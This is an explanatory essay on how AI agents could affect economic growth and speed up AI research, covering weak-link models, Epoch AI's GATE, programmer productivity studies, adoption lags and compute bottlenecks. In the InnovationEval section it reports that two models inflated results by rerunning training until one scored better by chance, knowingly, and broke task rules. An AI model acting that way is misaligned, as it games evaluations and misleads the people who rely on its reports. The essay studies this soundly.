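Doubling the number of machines raises output by only about 26% (2^(1/3) ≈ 1.26), because the same people have to run twice as many machines. Doubling output with machines alone takes eight times as many. Eventually, all investment goes into replacing worn-out equipment. Lasting growth then has to come from better technology or from population growth, which is slow.

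If agents can do the work in L, investors can double labour along with capital. Output then doubles too, and pays for the next doubling. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, describe this as the main lesson of research on explosive growth, which usually means growth above 30 percent a year. The growth rate is

share of output reinvested × yearly output per dollar of capital − share of capital that wears out.

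Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, start from an economy that reinvests 20 percent of its output, produces $0.40 a year per dollar of capital and loses 5 percent of its capital to wear. That gives

0.20 × 0.40 − 0.05 = 3 percent.

Reinvesting more would gradually push the $0.40 down if the workforce were fixed, but if labour could be built too, the figure would hold steady, or rise as chips got cheaper. Suppose a dollar of machines and chips produced $1 a year and 10 percent of them wore out each year. The economy would grow by 10 percent a year if it reinvested 20 percent of its output, and by 30 percent if it reinvested 40 percent.

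Growth would be faster still if some agents did research that improved A, because doubling the inputs would then more than double output. But the argument for faster growth doesn't depend on such research. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) summarises a case that most of AI's value will come from automating ordinary work across the economy, partly because research and development arguably contributed only modestly to productivity growth between 1988 and 2020. The argument for faster growth does require agents to do all the work in L, and the supply of land and energy to grow too.

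### When one step stays slow

Suppose a company needs 100 hours of work to put solar panels on a building: 90 hours of design, permits and accounts, and 10 hours on the roof. Agents then make the office work nearly free. If all the office staff learn to work on roofs, the same workforce can equip

1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10

times as many buildings. Running more agents can't raise this number, because the office work already costs almost nothing. To equip a hundred times as many buildings, the company would need robots to take over nine of the ten hours on the roof. If the office staff can't do roof work at all, the company saves money but installs panels no faster than before.

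Economists call steps like the roof work weak links. Across a whole economy, goods that machines make become cheap and take up a smaller part of people's budgets, while work that is hard to speed up becomes relatively expensive and takes up more. This is called Baumol's cost disease. According to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, farming once made up 90 percent of the economy, but its share fell to 0.8 percent after mechanisation. Making farming ten times as productive would now add little to total output.

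Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, compares AI with earlier computers. He is quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) as saying that a desktop machine today has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, yet its owner isn't 100 million times as productive. The US economy kept growing at about 2 percent a year. The comparison is a good warning against inferring growth rates from chip counts, but it is weaker evidence about agents, which may be able to take over many tasks that computers left to people. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) accepts that growth could accelerate once machines have taken over the vast majority of the "weak links", the tasks that limit overall output.

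### How much the weak links hold back

The strength of the effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one kind of work can make up for a shortage of another. An elasticity of 0 means production needs every kind of work in fixed proportions. At 1 or above, an unlimited supply of one kind can make up for any shortage of the others.

Jones and Tonetti ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of the economy, while the output of all other tasks stayed the same. With an elasticity σ below 1, total output would be multiplied by

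(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ)).

They apply this to software, which is about 2 percent of the economy, and to all mental work, which they estimate is a third.

| Elasticity | Extra output, software | Extra output, all cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3, at which unlimited free thinking makes the economy 19 percent larger. But this calculation assumes that the people replaced by machines do no other work. If they and their equipment could move to the remaining tasks and do them equally well, the exponent would be 1 ÷ (1 − σ) and the gain would be 78 percent. Not every accountant can become a good electrician, so the real gain would probably be between 19 and 78 percent.

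Jones and Tonetti also simulate growth over time, with machines gradually taking over more tasks. If machines keep improving relative to people as they have in US private business since 1950, income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent above its old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 percent a year by 2040. If some essential tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to about 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at their work. Otherwise, incomes in the model become infinite before 2060, which only means that the model stops being realistic.

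These simulations rest on shaky historical data. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate which tasks machines had taken over in each period, and they call this measurement "heroic." They estimate that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If automation was only half as fast as ChatGPT's estimates indicate, that minimum drops to 0.1 points.

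*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the disagreement about growth to how seriously each side takes weak links. The timing of automation also matters. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) puts growth in Jones's fastest scenario at 13 percent by 2040 but predicts at least 30 percent, mainly because its author expects earlier automation.

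### Epoch AI's GATE model

GATE is Epoch AI's simulation of the world economy. In it, investment pays for chips and for research that makes chips and software more efficient. Some of the computing power trains larger models, which can do more kinds of tasks, and the rest runs agents on tasks that models can already do. The agents' output helps fund further investment.

The model includes weak links. Its equation for combined labour, in *GATE* (2025), is

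T = (∫ (people + agents in task i)^ρ di)^(1/ρ),

where the integral adds up all tasks and ρ is below zero, so that a shortage in one task holds back the total. The default is ρ = −0.65, equivalent to an elasticity of about 0.6.

Potlogea and Ho report that with the default settings, growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI can do only 30 percent of tasks. For growth to reach 30 percent a year, AI must be able to do roughly 50 to 70 percent of tasks. They also ran a version with three assumptions that slow growth: investors are unsure how far automation can go, AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, and workers can't change tasks. When AI could do 40 percent of tasks, growth still reached 12 percent a year, about as fast as East Asian economies grew at their twentieth-century peak.

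A simpler calculation helps explain why 30 percent of tasks can be enough. Suppose the number of agents in those tasks is unlimited and output rises with labour to the power of 0.6. The table shows the one-off gain in output, before any extra investment in buildings and machines.

| Elasticity between tasks | Workers move to the other 70% of tasks | Workers stay where they are |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, as in GATE | 72% | 39% |
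| 0.3, as in Jones and Tonetti | 36% | 10% |

If the 72 percent gain arrives over three years, it adds 20 percent a year. GATE's high growth therefore depends on tasks that substitute for one another fairly well, workers who change jobs easily and, above all, rapid automation.

Automation is rapid in GATE partly because the model doesn't distinguish between mental and manual work. It limits how fast the supply of chips can grow, but with enough computing power, software can eventually do everything without robots. GATE also has no firms or markets. Instead, a single planner invests in whatever most benefits consumers over time, and spends $25 trillion on AI in 2025, roughly a quarter of world output. Actual US investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking was 1.4 percent of GDP in early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. Potlogea and Ho think the gap may mean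 that the world invests too little in AI, though they can't fully explain it. Investors may also know of obstacles that the model leaves out.

The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed GATE for Epoch AI, praised its treatment of computing but questioned its use of a single, constant ρ. An agent that helps an expert today may replace or supervise that expert later, so the relationship between human and AI work will change during the period the model covers. Golub also wanted more attention to new kinds of work that might appear as AI takes over existing work.

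Other omissions make GATE's growth too slow. Technology outside AI never improves in the model, and agents never raise productivity through scientific research. Potlogea and Ho call the default forecast of 23 percent growth in 2027 extremely unlikely, and Epoch AI warns users that the model's numbers are much less reliable than its general patterns. GATE is still a good reason to doubt that weak links alone rule out double-digit growth. Inference Magazine takes a position in between and expects AI to add 3 to 9 percent a year to growth in the near future, probably towards the low end.

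### What programmers have shipped

Software is the best place to look for weak links today, because programmers adopted agents early and leave detailed records. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who started using an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three kinds of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

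| Measure of output | Level with AI tools, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3× |
| Files changed | 3.9× |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8× |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
| Releases | 1.3× |

The gains are smaller for measures closer to finished software. Commits rose by 180 percent, but releases rose by only 30 percent. Agents tend to write long-winded code, which inflates the top rows but can't explain this gap. Demirer and colleagues attribute it to the human work between commit and release, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. The pattern for autocomplete fits an elasticity of about 0.25 between AI output and human effort, close to Jones and Tonetti's 0.3 and well below GATE's 0.6. This estimate is only suggestive because it comes from a very simple model of one industry.

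The gap between commits and releases is also somewhat smaller than it looks. Agents that work alone add to commits but not to releases, because they can't publish a release themselves. Excluding these agents, commits rose by about 140 percent. A release may also contain more improvements than it used to, which a count of releases would miss.

Use of the software has grown even less. The number of new apps increased in three of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't increase in any of the four. Many of the additional apps may be poor, or users may need time to find them. The data don't cover software that companies write for themselves, where agents could be more valuable.

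*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies one such company, a mid-sized business software firm. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output, measured in pull requests, within a year. In records from 802 developers, the average rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Other things also changed at the company over that period, so the paper's cautious estimate is that AI accounts for a 1.46-fold increase.

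Each reviewer soon had about twice as much to check, because total pull requests had grown 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold. The company coped by letting AI do much of the checking. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Human reviews also became more cursory, as the share of pull requests with written comments from a reviewer fell from 39 to 21 percent.

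These figures give a rough idea of how tight the bottleneck would otherwise have been. The number of pull requests with written human comments grew by a factor of

3.1 × 21 ÷ 39 = 1.7.

If the company had required such comments as often as before, and reviewers had written no more than they actually wrote, total output could have grown only 1.7-fold instead of 3.1-fold.

Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes than before, so the lighter review did no obvious damage. But reversals are a crude measure of quality, and some faults take years to appear. Bug fixes grew faster than new features, and He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the bugs were old or came from the new code. They also had no measure of how much the additional code was worth to customers.

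The two studies agree more closely than their headline numbers do, because pull requests, which come well before releases in Demirer's table, rose 2.5-fold there. But the company studied by He and colleagues also shows that a weak link needn't be permanent. Review limits output as long as a person has to do it, and this company automated much of it in less than a year.

### How long adoption takes

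Even when agents can do a task, organisations may need years to make good use of them. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor developed this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world but remained tools under human control.

Narayanan restated the argument in a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology). New technology passes through four stages: better models, useful products, early adoption, and finally a reorganisation of work around the technology. The last stage takes decades, and Narayanan says it has hardly started even in software. When electricity arrived, factory owners first put electric generators where their steam engines had been and gained little. The large gains came about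 40 years later, after they had redesigned factories around the assembly line and changed how they hired and trained workers.

Narayanan divides a programmer's job into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering something the company can answer for. Coding was perhaps a third of the work to begin with. Making it free would therefore speed up the whole job by at most

1 ÷ (1 − 1/3) = 1.5,

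which is not far above the 1.3-fold rise in releases. Reliability is another obstacle. In tests of models released over about two years, Narayanan's team found that accuracy shot up while reliability improved by only 5 to 10 percentage points. A company can't leave an agent alone with important work if it fails unpredictably.

Narayanan makes an exception for a future break with the past, such as AI that improves itself, though he doubts that even this would quickly put everyone out of work. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* bases its reply on that exception, predicting that self-improvement will begin within 2 to 10 years and produce models so capable that today's limits no longer matter. Other critics object to the comparison with older technologies. *AI is not normal technology* argues that a gradual impact wouldn't show that AI is like them, and *Is AI as normal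 technology a misnomer?* questions calling a technology normal if it could eventually replace people in most of their work.

Electricity may also be a poor guide to how fast companies will adopt agents. Agents can write the software that connects them to a company's systems and test new ways of working, whereas electric motors couldn't help redesign factories. Developers in He and colleagues' study gained 44 percent in projects started since 2022 but only 12 percent in older ones, and the smaller gain was statistically uncertain. New companies, which have no old systems to rebuild, could therefore adopt agents much faster than established ones. Clinical trials and changes in the law will still take years.

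Slow adoption would rule out explosive growth, but agents could still raise growth substantially. By the earlier calculation, unlimited agents in 30 percent of tasks would raise output by 36 to 72 percent if workers moved to other tasks. Spread over 30 years, that would add 1 to 1.8 percentage points to annual growth, raising the US economy's usual rate from 2 percent to about 3 to 3.8 percent.

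## Could many copies speed up AI research itself?

Agents have probably already sped up AI research. Anthropic's models seem to have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did before, and AI assistance probably accounts for most of the increase. It is much less certain that the speedup can become self-reinforcing. That depends on whether additional agents would make up for new ideas getting harder to find, and estimates differ on whether they would.

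### More agents than researchers

The leading AI companies employ perhaps 10,000 people in all, so it doesn't take many agents to outnumber their staff. The five largest labs' 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 correspond to about 2.4 million GB300-equivalents. At 1 to 5 agents per GB300 on the most capable models, a twentieth of that could run

0.05 × 2.4 million × (1 to 5) = 120,000 to 600,000 agents.

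Many of the chips were older types that run far fewer agents, but even a tenth of this number would exceed the companies' staff. In Dean's forecast for *AI 2027*, AI researchers likewise use only 6 percent of the leading company's chips.

AI companies can also put agents to work faster than most employers can. Their researchers do nearly everything on computers, know the models well, and don't need customers' approval to change how they work. Their research also produces better agents. Agents that make AI models more efficient let the same chips run more agents, unlike agents that make accounting more efficient.

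### The software feedback loop

Software efficiency, A, is the amount of useful work a model does with a given amount of computing. Epoch AI estimates that better software cuts the computing needed to train a model of a given capability about sixfold each year. The feedback loop depends on a related reduction in the computing needed to run a model. If an equally capable model needs half as much computing to run, A doubles and the same chips can run twice as many copies.

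Suppose agents do all the research, and C is the computing power that runs them. The number of copies is then

L = A × C.

Economists who study innovation often assume that progress depends on the number of researchers and on how much they have already discovered. For software, that gives

growth rate of A = k × L^λ × A^(−β),

where k is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how well researchers work in parallel. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. At λ = 0.6, they make it only 1.52 times as fast (2^0.6), because they duplicate work and wait for one another. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 0.8, once efficiency has doubled, the same number of researchers improve it only 57 percent as fast as before (2^−0.8).

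Replacing L with A × C gives

growth rate of A = k × C^λ × A^(λ − β).

If C is fixed, only A changes on the right side of the equation. When λ is greater than β, the exponent is positive, so each improvement speeds up the next. When λ is smaller, each improvement slows the next, and when the two are equal, growth is steady. Research therefore keeps accelerating on a fixed stock of chips only if λ ÷ β exceeds 1.

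The table shows how long successive doublings of A take if λ is 0.6 and the first doubling takes three months.

| | β = 0.4 | β = 0.6 | β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ ÷ β | 1.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| First doubling | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| Fifth doubling | 1.7 months | 3 months | 5.2 months |
| Tenth doubling | 0.9 months | 3 months | 10.4 months |
| All ten doublings | 17 months | 30 months | 61 months |

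Ten doublings let the same chips run 1,024 times as many copies, so 100,000 agents become about 100 million. That happens within about five years even in the last column, where progress is fading. In the first column, the formula would produce infinitely many doublings in 23 months. Growth has to slow down before then, because a model can't do useful work without any computing. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* includes such a limit in its version of the model.

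Progress also fades only if the stock of chips stays the same. If C grows 2.5-fold a year, as chip sales have recently, then in the last column the extra chips offset the slowdown from harder ideas, and A keeps doubling about every three months. A ratio below 1 rules out runaway growth from software alone, but progress can stay fast for as long as companies keep adding chips.

The assumption that agents do all the research matters more. By Amdahl's law, research speeds up at most tenfold if people still do a tenth of the work at their old pace. Davidson and Houlden start their scenario at the point where AI can fully automate AI research, so their results don't show how close that point is.

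### When researchers work in parallel

If AI companies had a hundred times as many equally good researchers, progress would be 16 times as fast with λ at 0.6 but only 4 times as fast with λ at 0.3. Nobody has measured λ for large populations of research agents. It could be lower than for people, because copies share blind spots, or higher, because they need no training. λ also depends on how the operator organises the work, since Wang and colleagues' small teams mostly did better than agents working separately.

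Operators can avoid some of the loss by running fewer copies at higher speed. If every researcher works twice as fast, and experiments keep up, a year of research takes six months, whereas doubling their number helps only by a factor of 2^λ. The amount of research is then proportional to

speed × (number of copies)^λ.

By the earlier estimates for Kimi K2.6, one rack can run 11,700 sessions at 35 tokens per second or 1,400 at 200. With λ at 0.5, the first option comes to 35 × √11,700 = 3,800 and the second to 200 × √1,400 = 7,500. The faster copies would get about twice as much research done, even though the rack would produce fewer tokens per second in total.

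### Estimates of the ratio

Past data can provide an estimate of λ ÷ β. If a field improves at a steady rate, the growth in the number of researchers must exactly offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In that case,

λ ÷ β = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of researchers.

If efficiency doubles 1.4 times while the number of researchers doubles once, the ratio is 1.4. Besiroglu, Erdil and Ho (2024), three researchers at Epoch AI, estimated this ratio for several kinds of software. They found a ratio of about 1.4 for computer vision, where efficiency means how little computing it takes to train a model to recognise images with a given accuracy. For Stockfish, a chess program whose development is unusually well documented, the ratio was about 0.8.

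Eth and Davidson (2025), writing for the research organisation Forethought, argued from such estimates that AI progress could plausibly keep accelerating once AI automates the research. Davidson and Houlden built on that work with a central estimate of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. With λ at 0.6, each doubling would take 93 percent as long as the one before at the central estimate, a slow acceleration. It would take 1.9 times as long at the bottom of the range and about three quarters as long at the top.

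The two Forethought papers aren't independent evidence for a ratio above 1, because both draw heavily on the estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues, as *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* acknowledges. Those estimates also have weaknesses. Researchers gained computing power for their experiments over the same years, so a method that credits all the progress to their growing numbers will put the ratio too high. Counting researchers is also difficult, because a few people may produce most of the important ideas and companies keep much of their work secret. The estimate for computer vision measures the computing power needed to train a model, but the number of agents depends on the computing power needed to run one.

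The simple model treats better software only as a way to run more copies, but researchers can also use it to build more capable agents. One of these may find ideas that a thousand weaker agents would miss, so an estimate based on efficiency alone could put the ratio too low. The ratio could also change over time, for example by falling as software approaches the limit of what a chip can do.

### What agents do at OpenAI

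OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, the company's median researcher used more than $600 of agent work a day at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. Tunguz (2026), in *Is the 3x AI Productivity Gain just a Computer that Never Sleeps?*, puts the median for late March at $14, based on OpenAI's chart. That is a 43-fold rise in less than five months, and Epoch AI finds that the researchers' spending has recently doubled about every month. This can't continue for long, since another year of monthly doublings would bring the median to $2.5 million a day.

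Agents' running time has grown less dramatically. Until June, OpenAI's agents worked fewer hours in total than its researchers did. By mid-August they worked 3.1 eight-hour days for each day a researcher worked. That is

3.1 × 8 = 25 hours,

or about one agent running day and night for every researcher. The $600 figure fits this fairly well. At the $38 an hour calculated earlier for an agent on Claude Fable 5.2, it would pay for 16 hours, and $7,000 would pay for almost eight agents around the clock.

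OpenAI reports that its researchers now write code faster and run more experiments. In August, each active experimenter ran more experiments than in any month since the company began tracking this in January 2025. The company's computing power also grew substantially over that time, so agents may not account for the whole increase. Researchers also ask colleagues for technical help less often. Attendance fell at several teams' sessions for troubleshooting experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

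The agents still depend on people for direction. In the six months before the report, researchers had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work, using Epoch AI's list of more than sixty research tasks. Writing code was the largest category in January and has grown since. Technical help and the monitoring of training runs have also grown, but high-level planning is still a tiny fraction of what the agents write.

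By its own measurements, OpenAI has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The company cautions that the overall pace of progress probably won't rise as fast as these measures of activity, because the parts of research that are hardest to automate will take up more and more of people's time.

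### What Claude does at Anthropic

Claude wrote 80 percent of Anthropic's code by June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. A securities filing from October puts the share for September above 90 percent and reports that engineers contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. As the amount of code grew, human review became the bottleneck.

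Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that growth in code can be evidence about research productivity, though others at METR disagree. Suppose coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and every project needs fixed amounts of coding and other work. If coding became instant, the researcher could complete only twice as many projects and would need only twice as much code. If researchers choose to produce much more code than that, they must be getting something from it, such as the chance to try more ideas. Kwa thinks Anthropic's researchers may well have become more than twice as productive. But some of the extra code may be padding, or belong to small projects that nobody would have bothered with before.

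Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* is an attempt to measure the models' share of the company's research more directly. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work that Claude led.

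If that 26 percent took no human time at all and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go

1 ÷ (1 − 0.26) = 1.35

times as fast. The true effect could be larger, since Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, since supervision takes time and experiments take as long as before.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI.) The extrapolation assumes that the remaining work will be about as easy to hand over as the first quarter of it was. The small share of planning in OpenAI's data is a reason to doubt that, because companies give agents the easiest work first.

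### Can agents do research without people?

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, Epoch AI's test of whether a model can carry out the whole process of discovery alone. Agents had to invent a better way to refine a language model after its main training. The test compared their methods with SDPO, a recently published method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had not seen the SDPO paper. Each got 3,000 hours of chip time for experiments and no internet access.

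Fable 5 found no improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but its method slowed training and seems to be copied from earlier techniques. When Epoch AI corrected for the slower training and excluded gains that came from breaking the task's rules, the figure fell to 15 percent.

Both agents also exaggerated their results. They repeated almost identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and their reasoning shows that they knew this would inflate the result. Fable 5 described the reruns in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". A company that ran thousands of such agents would need people or reliable tests to check their findings, and the checking could take up much of the time the agents saved.

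Although GPT-6 Astra's training data probably included the SDPO paper, the model rebuilt only part of the method. It got the highest score but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. Agents therefore have trouble both finding ideas and carrying them out.

Owen and Bye conclude that AI is still far from automating AI research, though they note that recent models do far better than those of a year earlier. The test covers only one discovery, and it sets a high bar. The agents had to match SDPO, an idea that had already succeeded, and most human researchers with 3,000 hours of chip time wouldn't have invented it either.

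Agents do much better when somebody else chooses the problem. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems and had them design experiments, draw conclusions and decide what to try next. A separate coding agent ran the experiments, so that the results would reflect judgement rather than programming skill. Twenty-four human experts also took part, and the best human attempt on each problem served as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the experts' results with 2.3 times less computing, at about a thirtieth of the cost per run. The uncertainty is large (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

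In TasteVal, the best models' advantage has doubled about every three months since December 2025 when measured by computing saved, compared with every 14 months before. But there is no such change in the final score, where the doubling time is 14.6 months throughout.

The two tests' results are compatible because TasteVal supplies the problem and a working coder, while InnovationEval supplies neither. They suggest that agents can already speed up research in which people pick the direction and check the results, which is also how OpenAI describes its own use of agents. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports similar weaknesses but leaves open whether those weaknesses will slow progress. A lab whose people have plenty of good ideas may gain more from agents that test those ideas than from agents that think of new ones.

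### Has progress sped up?

Code, spending and agent hours measure activity. To measure progress, METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data, including results for unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main results. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then. The 95 percent confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8.

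METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. That is about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. This fits with Anthropic's August risk report, in which the company said that AI had made research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. However, METR thinks that factors other than AI probably played a larger part in late 2025.

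Other ways of analysing the same scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its competitors tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so models may be improving more slowly at less well-defined work.

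Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR took no payment and was free to publish its overall conclusions, so there is little reason to think it was saying what Anthropic wanted to hear. But METR also says that much of the removed evidence could support more than one interpretation.

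Public data show the acceleration less clearly. Mowshowitz observes that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise a steady rate of progress. Scores can also jump for reasons other than AI doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that progress on several measures became two to three times as fast when companies introduced models that reason before they answer. The first such model came out in September 2024, long before agents did much research.

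Even a real doubling wouldn't show that the feedback loop was running. When agents take over part of the work, research speeds up once and then stays at the new pace until they take over more. If the loop were running, each gain in efficiency would lead to further gains even if the agents' share of the work stayed the same.

A year of data may be too little to tell the difference. Suppose agents did all the research, λ was 0.6 and the ratio was 1.2, Davidson and Houlden's central estimate. If software efficiency took three months to double at first, after a year the loop alone would make progress a little over a third faster. Giving the agents 2.5 times as many chips would make it 73 percent faster (2.5^0.6 = 1.73), even with no software improvement. In the short run, a company would therefore gain more speed from new chips than from the loop.

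## Would scarce compute for experiments stop that acceleration?

Scarce compute would stop the acceleration if researchers had to test each idea on models nearly as large as the best ones. If small experiments are enough, agents could keep speeding up research on the same chips for much longer. The evidence is mixed. Many of the improvements in today's models came from small experiments, but the most important one of the past decade saves far more compute on large models than on small ones.

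AI research is largely trial and error. A researcher with an idea for improving training tries it on some models and keeps it if it helps. Agents can supply more ideas and write the code for the tests, but every test takes chip time. Running more agents doesn't add chip time, and the agents use chips that could otherwise run experiments.

Inference Magazine quotes a Google DeepMind researcher's guess that work on the company's Gemini models would go about five times as fast with ten times as much compute. The magazine argues that chips must be the scarcer input, because a lab with idle chips could hire more researchers, who cost far less. On this view, a lab should not run AI researchers until they have better ideas than its best people.

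### A ceiling on research

The feedback loop described above treats agents as the only input to research. Economists often combine two inputs with a constant-elasticity production function:

R = (½ × L^ρ + ½ × K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

L is the labour that agents supply, K is the compute for experiments, R is the resulting research effort, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between L and K. L and K both start at 1, so R does too.

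Suppose the number of agents grows without limit while K stays at 1. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero and R approaches

(½)^(1/ρ) = 2^(σ ÷ (1 − σ)).

The ceiling is 2 at an elasticity of 0.5 and 16 at 0.8. At 1 or above, there is none.

| Elasticity | 2× the agents | 10× | 1,000× | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 1.38 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5 |
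| 0.8 | 1.39 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 32 | no ceiling |

Software efficiency then improves according to

growth rate of A = k × R^λ × A^(−β).

If λ is 1, the table also shows how much faster progress becomes. If λ is 0.6, the ceiling of 16 drops to 5.3. Even in the fastest case above, where β is 0.4, progress would slow near the ceiling, with each doubling of efficiency taking 2^0.4 ≈ 1.3 times as long as the one before.

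The equal weights in the formula may overstate how useful agents are. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out that if a company spends efficiently, each input's weight equals its share of the spending. They cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of training a model. Giving labour a weight of one third lowers the ceilings to 1.5 and 5. At an elasticity of 1, these weights imply that ten times the compute makes research 10^(2/3) = 4.6 times as fast, close to the DeepMind researcher's guess.

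METR estimates that AI has sped up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7, which would already exceed a ceiling of 1.5. That is some reason to doubt an elasticity as low as 0.5, although Anthropic was also adding chips, which raises the ceiling.

### What companies bought when chips got cheaper

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from AI companies' choices. Chips have become much cheaper per operation, while researchers' pay has risen. A company that can easily use compute in place of researchers should respond by buying far more compute per researcher, and a company that can't should change its mix only a little. In logarithms,

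change in compute per researcher = σ × change in (wages ÷ price of compute).

Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for various years from 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Measuring compute in operations gave a σ of 2.58, which means no ceiling. Measuring it in experiments close to the size of a company's largest models gave −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

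An invented example shows how the same purchases can support both answers. Suppose wages double, compute becomes ten times cheaper, and a company buys 50 times as much compute per researcher. Wages have risen 20-fold relative to compute, so

σ = ln 50 ÷ ln 20 = 1.3.

Now suppose the best models also take 100 times as much compute to train. An experiment of that size costs ten times as much as before, or five times as much relative to wages. Each researcher gets half as many of them, so

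σ = ln 2 ÷ ln 5 = 0.4.

The company has given up few experiments considering how expensive they have become, which suggests that it can't easily do without them.

The estimate based on operations uses better data. But if it were right, accounting for the size of the largest models shouldn't have changed it, and it changed a great deal. Calculating compute prices differently also lowers the estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, which would imply a ceiling again, though with equal weights that ceiling would be above 300.

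The estimate based on large experiments has a worse problem. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute. That assumption makes the number of large experiments constant, but the estimate depends on changes in that number. The one-third figure also looks wrong. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that in 2024 OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research and development compute as on final training runs. A constant error wouldn't affect σ, but a ratio that changed over the years could distort both estimates.

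Whitfill and Wu are also among the authors of Cunningham and colleagues' newer paper, which calls their findings inconclusive.

### Do experiments have to be large?

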